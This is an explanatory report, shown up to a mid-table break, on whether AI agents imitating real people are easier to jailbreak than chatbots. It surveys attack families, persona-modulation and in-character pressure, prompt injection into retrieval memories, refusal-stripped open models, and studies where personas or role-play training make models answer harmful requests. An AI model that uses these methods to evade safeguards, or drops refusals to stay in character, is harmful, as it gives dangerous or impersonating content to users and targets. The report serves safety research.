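# Whether AI agents that imitate real people can be manipulated into producing harmful content, compared with jailbreaking chatbots

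## What these agents are and what a jailbreak is

An imitation agent is an AI system that speaks or acts as a particular real person. Its builder takes a general language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and gives it material about the person, such as an interview transcript, survey answers or years of private messages. The model then answers as that person might. Researchers also call these agents digital twins, clones or generative agents. Social scientists want to use them as stand-ins for survey respondents. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) imagine one that answers email as its owner would, and another that grandchildren could consult after the owner's death.

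General chatbots refuse many harmful requests, but users have found ways around the refusals. People disagree about whether the same methods work equally well, or better, on agents that imitate real people. They also disagree about whether that comparison matters much next to the harm someone can do by using another person's name. The *underlying model* is the general language model that an imitation agent or chatbot runs on. The *persona* is the identity, real or invented, that someone tells or trains the model to adopt.

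### Three ways to build an imitation agent

The simplest method is to put the personal material in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. The best-known example is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared that November as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and has since been revised. The researchers recruited 1,052 US adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party, and had an AI voice interviewer talk to each of them for about two hours. The script came from an existing sociological project and covered topics from the participant's life story to their views on current social issues. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words.

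The whole transcript went into the prompt, along with an instruction to predict how this person would answer a given question. In the 2024 version, the prompt also included notes on the transcript that the model had written beforehand in the role of a psychologist, an economist, a political scientist or a demographer. Nobody retrained the model for this. In the study, the agents filled in questionnaires, played economic games and took part in experiments, which is quite different from holding a conversation in somebody's voice.

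A decade of messages will rarely fit in a prompt, so an agent can use a *retrieval memory*, a store of facts or past messages that it searches for each reply, adding the closest matches to its prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues made one for their lead author from 434,085 messages sent and received on six platforms between 2013 and 2024. Software cut the archive into short chunks and, for each reply, fetched the 50 most similar to the current chat. The prompt also held a personality test, a description of the author's writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. The full prompt was about 31,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), of which 25,000 were old messages.

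*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on a smaller set of examples, such as one person's messages. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), Guo, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on a volunteer's private messages, about 72,000 over roughly ten years, and compared the result with retrieval and with combinations of the two. Fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. People who knew the volunteer found the combinations most convincing. *IMPersona* (2025) also combines fine-tuning on a person's messages with a retrieval memory.

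The important difference for safety is that fine-tuning changes the underlying model, while prompting and retrieval leave it, including its safety training, as the developer released it.

### Neighbours that are easy to confuse with them

An assistant that knows a great deal about its user is not an imitation agent. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish "personalized" agents, which are tools customised for someone, from "personal" agents, which replicate someone, though both can use the same data. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages, which gives it access to the sort of archive from which a builder could make an imitation. ChatGPT remains an assistant as long as it speaks as one, but the distinction is less clear once it writes messages that go out under the user's name.

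Agents that play fictional characters are the other related type. Before the interview study, Park's group gave 25 agents a paragraph of invented biography each and placed them in a virtual town, where they made meals and planned a party (Stanford HAI, *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, 2025). Those agents only had to be believable, whereas an agent that imitates a real person can be wrong about that person, and its words can be mistaken for theirs. Imitating real people also seems harder. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on social media users, people in private and group chats, and characters from novels, and the models did best on the characters. A jailbreak result for a fictional character may therefore not carry over to an agent that imitates a real person, even if both run on the same model.

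### How faithful they are

*Role fidelity* is how closely a model's output matches the person or character it plays. The 85% figure that made imitation agents famous compares their accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. In the 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues, the agents matched participants' answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, 68.85% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 0.85.

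The revised study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, but the results changed less than one might expect. Agents given only the interview score 69.4%, and adding the person's answers to other survey questions raises that to 72.8%. The participants' own consistency on the revised set of questions is 79.5%, while giving everybody the sample's most common answer scores 59.3%. Measured from that baseline, the interview covers about half the distance to the participants' own consistency, and the combined material covers about two thirds. In the economic games, where participants had real money at stake, agents given richer material did no better.

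*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much weaker match between people and their digital twins. The researchers gave each twin its human's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes on both the humans and the twins. The average correlation between the humans' and twins' responses was 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers.

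The 0.20 and the 85% measure different things, so neither refutes the other. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues tested whether people who scored high had twins that also scored high, which isolates what is individual about a person. Raw agreement on a survey also gives an agent credit for knowing what most people say. The original interview study reported a higher correlation, but calculated it across questions within each person, so that figure also gives credit for knowing popular answers. The revised paper by Park and colleagues offers some evidence that simulations capture individuality. Simulations given interview and survey material agreed with the person they imitated 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time.

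These results all concern questionnaires. The most direct test of imitation in conversation is the Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues devised in 2026. A judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players, knowing that one is a particular friend and the other is imitating that friend, and then picks which one is the friend. In 30 rounds with only humans, judges picked correctly 17 times, which is consistent with guessing.

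The researchers then brought in their agent, which imitated the lead author, and recruited 20 of his friends and colleagues without telling them that an AI was involved. When the agent played the author and a friend played the impostor, judges chose the agent in 7 of 10 rounds. When the real author played against the agent, judges chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). With one imitated person and so few rounds, the results are too limited to show whether the agent beats a friend or loses to the original. But the agent was not obviously fake. When asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 participants reported no suspicion. The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

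How convincing an imitation seems depends a good deal on who judges it. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked his real replies above every simulation. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of him, preferred some of the simulations to his real replies. Someone using an imitation to deceive people would therefore presumably target strangers first.

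Judges in the Personal Imitation Game complained that the agent used too many emojis and repeated catchphrases, and one noticed that the supposed friend let an insult pass when the real man would have pushed back. The agent repeated itself even though its prompt forbade repeated messages, so writing a rule into a persona's prompt does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

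A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to give help or content it would normally refuse. A *refusal* is a response that declines a request, and an *in-character refusal* does so in the persona's voice. *Harmful compliance* is a response that supplies the harmful content. Some responses fall in between, such as a warning followed by half an answer, and each study needs a rule for classifying them. A service may also run an *output filter*, a separate system that checks the conversation and blocks harmful content regardless of persona.

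The standard measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests, under a given attack, that end in harmful compliance:

attack success rate = requests that end in harmful compliance ÷ harmful requests tried

Suppose a tester makes 50 harmful requests to an imitation agent, using the same attack each time, and the agent complies with 12 of them, a rate of 24%. To measure the attack's effect, the tester also has to make the same requests without it. If the agent complies with 4 of those, the baseline is 8% and the attack has added 16 percentage points. To measure the persona's effect, the tester has to use the same requests and attack on the underlying model without any persona. If that rate is also 24%, the imitation has made no measurable difference.

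*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is useful to measure a baseline without attacks. Across eight models with downloadable weights, 11.08% of responses were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% were unsafe under attack, so the baseline rate was well over half the rate under attack. The effect of the attacks varied widely between models. The three smaller models lost about 21 points of safety, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they recognised the form of the attack and refused. The small-model result is tentative, but it is relevant to builders of imitation agents because the model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned was below the benchmark's size limit for that group.

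Rates from different studies are often not comparable. One reason is the number of tries. Maple and colleagues count individual responses. Many other researchers count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works, and then persistence alone pushes the rate up. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

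An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The increase comes only from repeating the attack.

The other reason is how responses are judged. Nguyen and colleagues used two methods to score attacks that rely on translation. A crude method, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes on one model had only translated the request back into English. The crude method should be even less accurate for imitation agents. A real person who refuses to help with something vile does not use a chatbot's stock phrases, so a faithful in-character refusal could easily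 be counted as harmful compliance.

### Who might misuse an imitation

Three people are in a position to misuse an imitation agent, and they have very different powers.

The builder chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides whose data goes in. A builder who controls the model can also train away its refusals, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists among attacks on generative AI as "fine-tuning circumvention". Someone with that much control has little need to trick the agent in conversation. Building an agent is not difficult either. The system that Wellyanto and colleagues made needed no training or special hardware, and they warn that a motivated individual could build one without the imitated person's permission, for phishing or identity theft. That individual would lack the autobiography and personality test that the imitated author supplied himself. Responsible builders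 can limit the damage to some extent. According to Stanford HAI, Park's team restricts access to its agents, logs every use and lets participants withdraw.

When the user can only talk to the finished agent, the setting is that of an ordinary jailbreak, which NIST classes as a direct prompting attack. The comparison with chatbots is closest here, but the standard jailbreak figures still fit imperfectly. Maple and colleagues test one prompt and one response at a time and leave out agents and longer conversations, while an imitation of a friend or a public figure invites long, chatty exchanges. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that prompting alone cannot enforce limits on what such an agent may do, because prompts are open to jailbreaks, so the limits need independent controls.

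The outsider can also manipulate the agent without speaking to it, by planting instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Imitation agents with a retrieval memory seem especially exposed, because other people wrote much of what the memory contains. In the archive behind the Personal Imitation Game, the author had sent only 38.9% of the messages, and his 2,949 correspondents had sent the rest. That archive was fixed and the author had filtered it by hand, but an agent that kept adding new messages to its memory would take in text from anyone who wrote to its owner.

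## The case that an imitation is as easy to jailbreak as the model beneath it

The simplest reason to think imitation agents can be manipulated is that they run on the same models as ordinary chatbots. An early statement of this view appears in *AI That Feels Like A Real Person*, an undated Learn Prompting newsletter by Valeriia Kuka about the interview agents that Park and colleagues built. Kuka lists harmful content as a risk alongside fraud and impersonation, and argues in one sentence that because people can trick today's AI into breaking rules, they could manipulate these agents too. Kuka offers no evidence for this, and the passage leads into an advertisement for Learn Prompting's course in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

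Learn Prompting had a course to sell, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An imitation agent runs on a general language model.
2. Users can jailbreak that model.
3. The persona adds no protection that the model lacked.
4. Therefore users can jailbreak the imitation agent.

The conclusion follows if an attack reaches the model in much the same form through the imitation as it would directly, but it is quite weak. The second premise is true even if only one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, and then the argument shows only that the imitation will occasionally fail. Claiming that an imitation is *as easy* to jailbreak as a chatbot also requires assuming that the persona makes jailbreaking neither easier nor harder, and that both products have equally good defences around the model.

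A formula keeps these assumptions apart. Let p be the attack success rate on the bare underlying model, d the change in that rate (up or down) that the persona causes, and f the share of otherwise successful attacks that the product's output filter stops. Then

attack success rate on the product = (p + d) × (1 − f)

For a plain chatbot, d is zero. Suppose p is 8% and the chatbot's filter stops 90% of the attacks that get past the model, so the chatbot's rate is 0.8%. An imitation on the same model with no filter has a rate of 8%, ten times as high, even though its persona has no effect. Real filters are less predictable, since an attacker who knows about a filter will try to get around it. But the example shows why it matters whether someone compares an imitation with a finished chatbot or with the chatbot's model.

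The first premise is true of every imitation agent described so far, but less precise than it looks. Jailbreak figures for a released model are only a guide to how a fine-tuned version will behave. A hosted service can also use more than one model. When the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the same routing applied to an imitation, one model could answer a user's questions about the weather and another could answer questions about hacking.

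### How hard chat models are to jailbreak in late 2026

In 2023 the second premise was easy to support. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi et al., 2023) reported that assigning GPT-4 invented personas, each chosen to suit the request, raised its rate of harmful completions from 0.23% to 42.48%. The researchers left optional moderation filters off, so the figure describes the model more than the product. The same prompts also worked on Claude 2 (61.03%) and the open-weight Vicuna-33B (35.92%), which the researchers had not used to develop the attack.

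Since then, developers have trained their models against familiar tricks and put separate classifiers around them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks leading models to test their safeguards, has tracked how much harder these defences make jailbreaking. For certain kinds of malicious request, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the same change as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way round a model's rules that works for many requests. The institute still found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested.

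The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in May, reports a newer figure of the same order of magnitude. The institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team used thousands of automated prompts to overcome an initial refusal from another system, which the newspaper agreed not to name.

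These hours apply to the harms that developers guard against most closely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, the leader of the institute's red team describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The speaker attributes the gains in safety to effort and investment in specific defences, such as separate classifiers, and says that more capable models have not become safer by themselves. The ten-minute figure is probably more relevant to imitation agents, because fraud or harassment in somebody's name is not biological misuse.

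Expert hours can also overstate the work required of later attackers. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it until the developer blocks it. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so people no longer have to find them by hand.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is the most detailed recent test of jailbreak success rates. It covers three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A separate language model wrote the attacks without a human expert. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the response harmful.

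The attacks fall into four families. In a tree search, the attacking model drafts several versions of a request, drops those that make no progress and develops the rest. In iterative rewriting, it revises a prompt after each refusal. One-shot persuasion frames the request persuasively, without feedback. Fixed templates apply a stock disguise, such as an encoding or a well-known role-play script, to every request.

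| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The crude form of persona attack, which pastes a stock script in front of any request, has almost stopped working on the two models tested. But the fall from 42.48% to 0.17% is not a fair measure of progress, because Shah and colleagues tailored their personas to the request. Their method is closer to what Franco calls persuasion, a family of strategies that includes role-play and succeeds 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1. The improvement looks large, but it is hard to quantify because the two studies used different models, requests and judges.

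Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and the least robust on the attacks that all three faced. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by the time Fable 5.1 came out, which may explain part of the gap. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company's own account of its safety tests, also reports more undesirable answers to single harmful requests than recent models gave. If the inheritance argument holds strictly, an imitation that moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would have gone from 2.72% to 8.19% on Franco's attacks without any change to its persona. A builder who upgrades the underlying model therefore has a reason to test the agent again.

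Fable 5 returned no answer to 43.9% of the matched attempts, and an empty response can never count as harmful. Among attempts that got an answer, tree search success rates were much closer than across all attempts, at 9.74% on Fable 5, 10.13% on Opus 4.8 and 12.07% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion success rates still differed widely, at 0.69%, 3.07% and 9.50% respectively. So Fable 5 resisted persuasion, but most of its apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came from empty responses.

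In the tree searches against Fable 5.1, more than half of the successes (364 of 670) came at the first step, and the proportion for Fable 5 was similar. British experts spent six hours on ChatGPT, but they were looking for a universal jailbreak, which is much harder to achieve than a harmful answer to one request. Franco's requests also span ten categories, many of which developers defend less heavily than hacking or biology. Franco did not model the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product, which would lower the success rates further.

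Developers' own figures are narrower in scope. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the current GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the model's answers to the other 8.5% may be useless to an attacker, so 8.5% is not quite an attack success rate. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI adds that the improvement extends to longer exchanges, which would matter for an imitation that people chat with for an hour.

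Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) described the hacking safeguards on Fable 5 as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A jailbreak technique also prompted the US government to impose export controls on the model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and by September it had seen no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

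The dispute over what counts as a "real" jailbreak matters because an attack that gets a rude poem out of a model and one that gets working malware both make the second premise true, and headlines about them can sound the same. For an imitation agent, the ranking may differ from Anthropic's, since technically harmless text can still do damage under a real person's name.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace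 of development. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) places the decision in the context of mounting criticism of the company from the AI safety community, so Anthropic may have had other motives too. Still, a developer delaying its own products over its filters is fairly good evidence that jailbreaks remain a problem. The pause applies to new models, so it doesn't affect imitations that already run on older ones.

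### Models with downloadable weights

All of this concerns closed models, which users reach through the developer's servers. Someone who builds an imitation on an open-weight model downloads it and runs it independently. The refusals trained into the model come with the download, but the classifiers, account monitoring and other defences on the developer's servers do not. Anthropic could protect everyone who used Fable 5 by adding a classifier to the service in July, whereas a downloaded model stays as it was until whoever runs it changes it.

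The available numbers are consistent with open models being easier targets, but don't prove it. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, open-weight models gave unsafe responses 18.65% of the time under attack, more than double the highest overall rate for any attack in Franco's study of closed models (8.75%). The closed models did worse than that on some narrow topics, such as psychological manipulation, where the rate for Fable 5.1 was 45.6%. The two studies used different requests, attacks and scoring rules, so comparing their rates doesn't measure the difference between open and closed models. In the 2023 experiment by Shah and colleagues, the open model was the least vulnerable of the three.

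A builder can also remove the refusals altogether, or download a model from which somebody else has already removed them. Franco's study shows how practical this is. Franco needed an attacking model that would never refuse its task, and so used "abliterated" versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, which had been modified to no longer decline harmful requests. These versions had 32 billion and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), ran on local hardware, and were capable enough to jailbreak some of the most heavily defended models.

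A user doesn't need to jailbreak an imitation built on a model like that, because they can get harmful content just by asking. In the formula, p is close to 100% before any attack and f is zero, and the word "inherits" understates the problem. The inheritance argument still gives the right conclusion here, but anyone who uses figures for ChatGPT or Claude in the second premise will badly underestimate the risk.

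### What the persona and the product change

The third premise, that the persona adds no protection, is plausible for agents built by prompting. A persona prompt is more text for the model to read, and Wellyanto and colleagues warn that a jailbreak can override any limits the builder writes into it. The persona might still help somewhat, since a faithful imitation of a decent person ought to refuse harmful requests. The inheritance argument also assumes that taking on a role neither weakens nor strengthens refusal inside the model, but that is a separate empirical question.

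Limits outside the prompt can keep harmful content from users even if the model underneath is vulnerable. The survey agents of Park and colleagues answer questionnaires. If such a system passes on only the option that the agent picked, a user cannot extract a page of hacking instructions from it. A company could do something similar for a chat product by restricting it to a few topics and checking each reply with an output filter. The inheritance argument fails in such cases because users never receive most of what the model could produce. An imitation with narrow limits could well be harder to jailbreak than a general chatbot, which has to help with almost everything.

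Builders who use a closed model may get some of this protection without adding it themselves. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems that accompany the model, so an imitation whose traffic passes through them inherits a defence as well as the model's weakness. Anthropic's current top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Because much of the protection sits outside the model itself, two imitations of the same person, one built on each, would share their weights but could still differ a great deal in what they let through.

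Some protections come from the chatbot product rather than the underlying model. In its June tests of Fable 5, Anthropic found weaknesses in how the model handled self-harm and child safety, and largely addressed them through the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. A system prompt is the instructions a service gives the model before the user's first message. The September card for Fable 5.1 also attributes better handling of harmful requests to the claude.ai prompt. Someone who builds an imitation directly on the model writes a different system prompt, which contains the interview transcript or old messages. Unless the builder adds equivalent safety instructions, the imitation lacks the protection that the claude.ai prompt provides.

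An imitation may be easier to jailbreak than the chatbot people know, simply because the persona prompt replaced a safer one. This is a problem for the inheritance argument, even though the persona adds no protection and the imitation shares the model's weakness, as the argument assumes. A tester who compared the imitation with claude.ai would see a higher attack success rate and might blame the act of imitation. To check whether imitation is the cause, the tester would have to give the bare model the same safety instructions with and without the persona.

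Abuse may also be harder to monitor on an imitation service. OpenAI combines trained refusals and classifiers with offline detection of abuse, and treats accounts it assesses as higher risk more cautiously. A ChatGPT account usually corresponds to one user, but an imitation service may send all its users' conversations through the builder's account. OpenAI would then presumably find it harder to pick out one persistent attacker, unless the builder passes on some way of telling users apart.

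### How often anyone would exploit the weakness

The figures above measure how often people and programs succeed when they set out to break a model, using requests chosen because they are harmful. They don't measure how often models are abused in ordinary use. Franco points out that even a low success rate adds up over millions of interactions a day, which is true of a large chatbot service under steady attack. But a grandfather's digital twin with six users could have the same attack success rate as ChatGPT and never produce anything harmful, because nobody tries to jailbreak it.

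The inheritance argument matters most when one attack works on many agents. If a universal jailbreak defeats a popular model, every imitation built on that model is a potential target, including those whose builders have never heard of the attack. But the attack must still work when the model has a persona prompt, which can be very long. The 2023 transfer from GPT-4 to Claude 2 and Vicuna shows that a jailbreak can work across models, so it seems plausible that one could also work across prompts. However, a long record of someone's writing in the prompt could either weaken or strengthen the attack, and figures for the bare model can't show which.

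Someone who wants hacking instructions gains nothing from hearing them in a particular person's voice, so they have no reason to attack an imitation instead of a general chatbot unless the imitation's defences are weaker. Even then, a downloaded model with its refusals removed would be easier to use.

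## The case that imitating someone makes manipulation easier

In the formula for a product's attack success rate, d is the change that the persona causes. According to the inheritance argument, d is about zero. Other researchers have reason to think it is positive, because a model imitating a particular person may answer requests that a chatbot would decline.

Suppose someone asks an agent that imitates a blunt, foul-mouthed uncle to write an insulting message about a neighbour. A chatbot would refuse politely, but anyone who knew the uncle could tell that he hadn't written that refusal. Because the builder wants the agent to sound like him, each polite refusal counts as a failure of the imitation. An attacker then only has to ask for something the real man might have agreed to write, without cleverly disguising the request.

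Developers train models to refuse mostly in the voice of a helpful assistant, and a persona prompt suppresses that voice. If refusing is closely linked to that voice inside the model, suppressing it also makes the model less likely to refuse, even though the uncle could say no in his own words.

### When a refusal breaks character

People who build and test role-playing models often penalise or forbid breaks in character. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) score each reply for in-character consistency and deduct points if the model identifies itself as a language model. The role-play prompt that Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) use in *Beware of Your Po!* forbids the model to reveal that it is an AI and tells it not to be too formal or polite. *Character-R1* (2026) describes training role-playing agents by reinforcement learning, with rewards for fidelity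 to the role.

Graders can make exceptions for safety. An example specification in *RoleFUZZER* (2026), for a villain in a fantasy game, penalizes the model for admitting that it is an AI, but requires it to calm things down at once if the player uses a safeword, asks to stop or seems truly distressed. These exceptions protect the player but don't cover requests for dangerous information, so a model that followed the specification closely could still face the conflict.

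Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested whether a persona's effect on safety fades along with the persona. They had seven models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the Disney villain Gaston. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds, and at ten points the researchers inserted questions from XSTest, a set that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar.

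At the start, the models with personas answered more of the unsafe requests than the same models without them. As the conversations went on, the models slipped out of character and refused more of the unsafe requests, moving towards the refusal rate without a persona. This is what we would expect from the fidelity argument. However, both changes happened as the conversations got longer, so the experiment can't show that the loss of character caused the extra refusals. The personas also made the models refuse more of the harmless requests at first, so the models got worse at telling the two kinds apart rather than just more compliant. The experiment also used only plain requests, without jailbreaks.

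Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, set out to measure the trade-off directly. They took nine models, all now old (versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral, Qwen, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), and gave each a set of safety questions and a set of role-play tests. They then turned the average safety score S and the average role-play score U into two shares:

safety share = e^S ÷ (e^S + e^U)

role-play share = e^U ÷ (e^S + e^U)

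This part of the study is weak evidence because the two shares always add up to one, so one has to fall whenever the other rises. The researchers interpret the results as a significant trade-off in every model, but a model that was excellent at both would still appear to trade one for the other.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They identified 21 villains among the 95 English-speaking characters in RoleBench, a collection of role-play dialogue, then trained LLaMA-3-8B on mixtures in which villains supplied between 0% and 50% of the dialogue. As the villains' share grew, the model scored worse on questions about offensiveness and bias, and better on knowledge of the role, style and portrayal of negative social behaviour. The safety questions are multiple-choice, so the decline shows that the model picked worse answers, but not that it would write something harmful if asked.

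Tang and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with three standard methods that further train a model to prefer some responses over others. On LLaMA-3-8B, all three methods improved role-play and reduced safety. The method with the best role-play score raised it from 0.593 to 0.632 and lowered safety from 0.550 to 0.482. The results were less consistent on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, where one method slightly raised safety and another lowered both scores. So rewarding a model for better role-play can reduce its safety, but doesn't always.

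They attribute the villains' effect to "risk coupling", in which a character is most likely to give an unsafe answer when the request fits the character's own story. A bomb-making villain, for example, is more likely to answer unsafely when asked about bombs than when asked about tax fraud. If the same holds for real people, the risky requests for an imitation would be those close to the person's job, interests or opinions, and a test that uses a general set of harmful requests could miss most of them.

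### Toxic language from real names

In the best-known experiment with the names of real people, *Toxicity in CHATGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) tested 90 personas on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in its early months. The personas included 69 historical or public figures, 12 common names from six countries, and nine bare descriptions such as "a good person" or "a terrible person". The prompt only told the model to copy the persona's style and choice of words, and included no material from interviews or archives.

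The researchers then asked each persona to say something negative about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions, races and professions. An automatic classifier scored each response for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers also estimated how often the model answered requests for toxic content instead of declining.

| Persona | Average toxicity | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
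| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 59% |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 55% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| "A terrible person" | 0.64 | 94% |

The headline figure, a sixfold rise in toxicity, comes from "a terrible person" and its near-synonyms, which aren't imitations of anyone. Dictators scored a little under four times the default, and businesspeople about one and a half times. These scores are on the high side because the researchers generated five responses for each pair of persona and subject and kept the most toxic. When they asked the model to complete unfinished sentences instead, the dictators' average toxicity was only 0.16, compared with 0.09 without a persona.

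The response rates in the last column support the fidelity argument more than the toxicity scores do. With no persona, the model answered 13% of the requests. As a businessperson it answered 52%, although its answers were hardly more toxic than usual. Imitating even a bland public figure seems to have removed many refusals without adding much harmful content. However, some of those answers may have been refusals in the persona's own words, if the method recognised only the stock apology of an AI language model.

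Deshpande and colleagues measured toxic language, not resistance to attack. Nobody in their experiment tried to get around a refusal, and a rude paragraph about a country gives its reader no dangerous capability. The personas also sometimes produced toxic text without being prompted to be negative, which is more worrying for an imitation agent. When they were asked just to say something about a subject, more than 8% of responses scored above 0.5.

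In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the experiment on newer models. They translated the personas, dropped those they considered culturally inappropriate, and tested the rest on Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard, collecting more than 1.4 million responses about 240 social groups. Personas still raised toxicity, though the size of the increase varied a lot between models. Some combinations of persona and social group raised it more than 40-fold.

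That 40-fold increase is less dramatic than it looks next to the earlier sixfold rise, because it describes the worst combinations among thousands, while the sixfold rise is an average over many subjects. It also requires a default score below 0.025, since the classifier's scores stop at 1. The repeat does show that two more years of safety training, in a different country, hadn't removed the effect. Like the original, it measured what models say about groups of people and whether they decline to answer, without trying to jailbreak them.

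### When training changes the model

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it could weaken refusals more than a prompt would. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B, one for each English-speaking RoleBench character. They gave each copy 520 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. The original model refused 98.46% of them, while the role-trained copies refused 74.78% on average. Over the same training, the average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32.

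A more detailed test used ten of the characters, with three different models trained on each, and added two more sets of harmful requests and five jailbreak methods. The percentages below are refusal rates averaged over the ten characters, so higher is safer.

| Model | Plain requests, before and after training | Jailbreaks, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.06% → 72.97% | 78.80% → 46.10% |
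| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.31% → 81.31% | 45.60% → 47.34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.10% → 91.44% | 30.40% → 35.94% |

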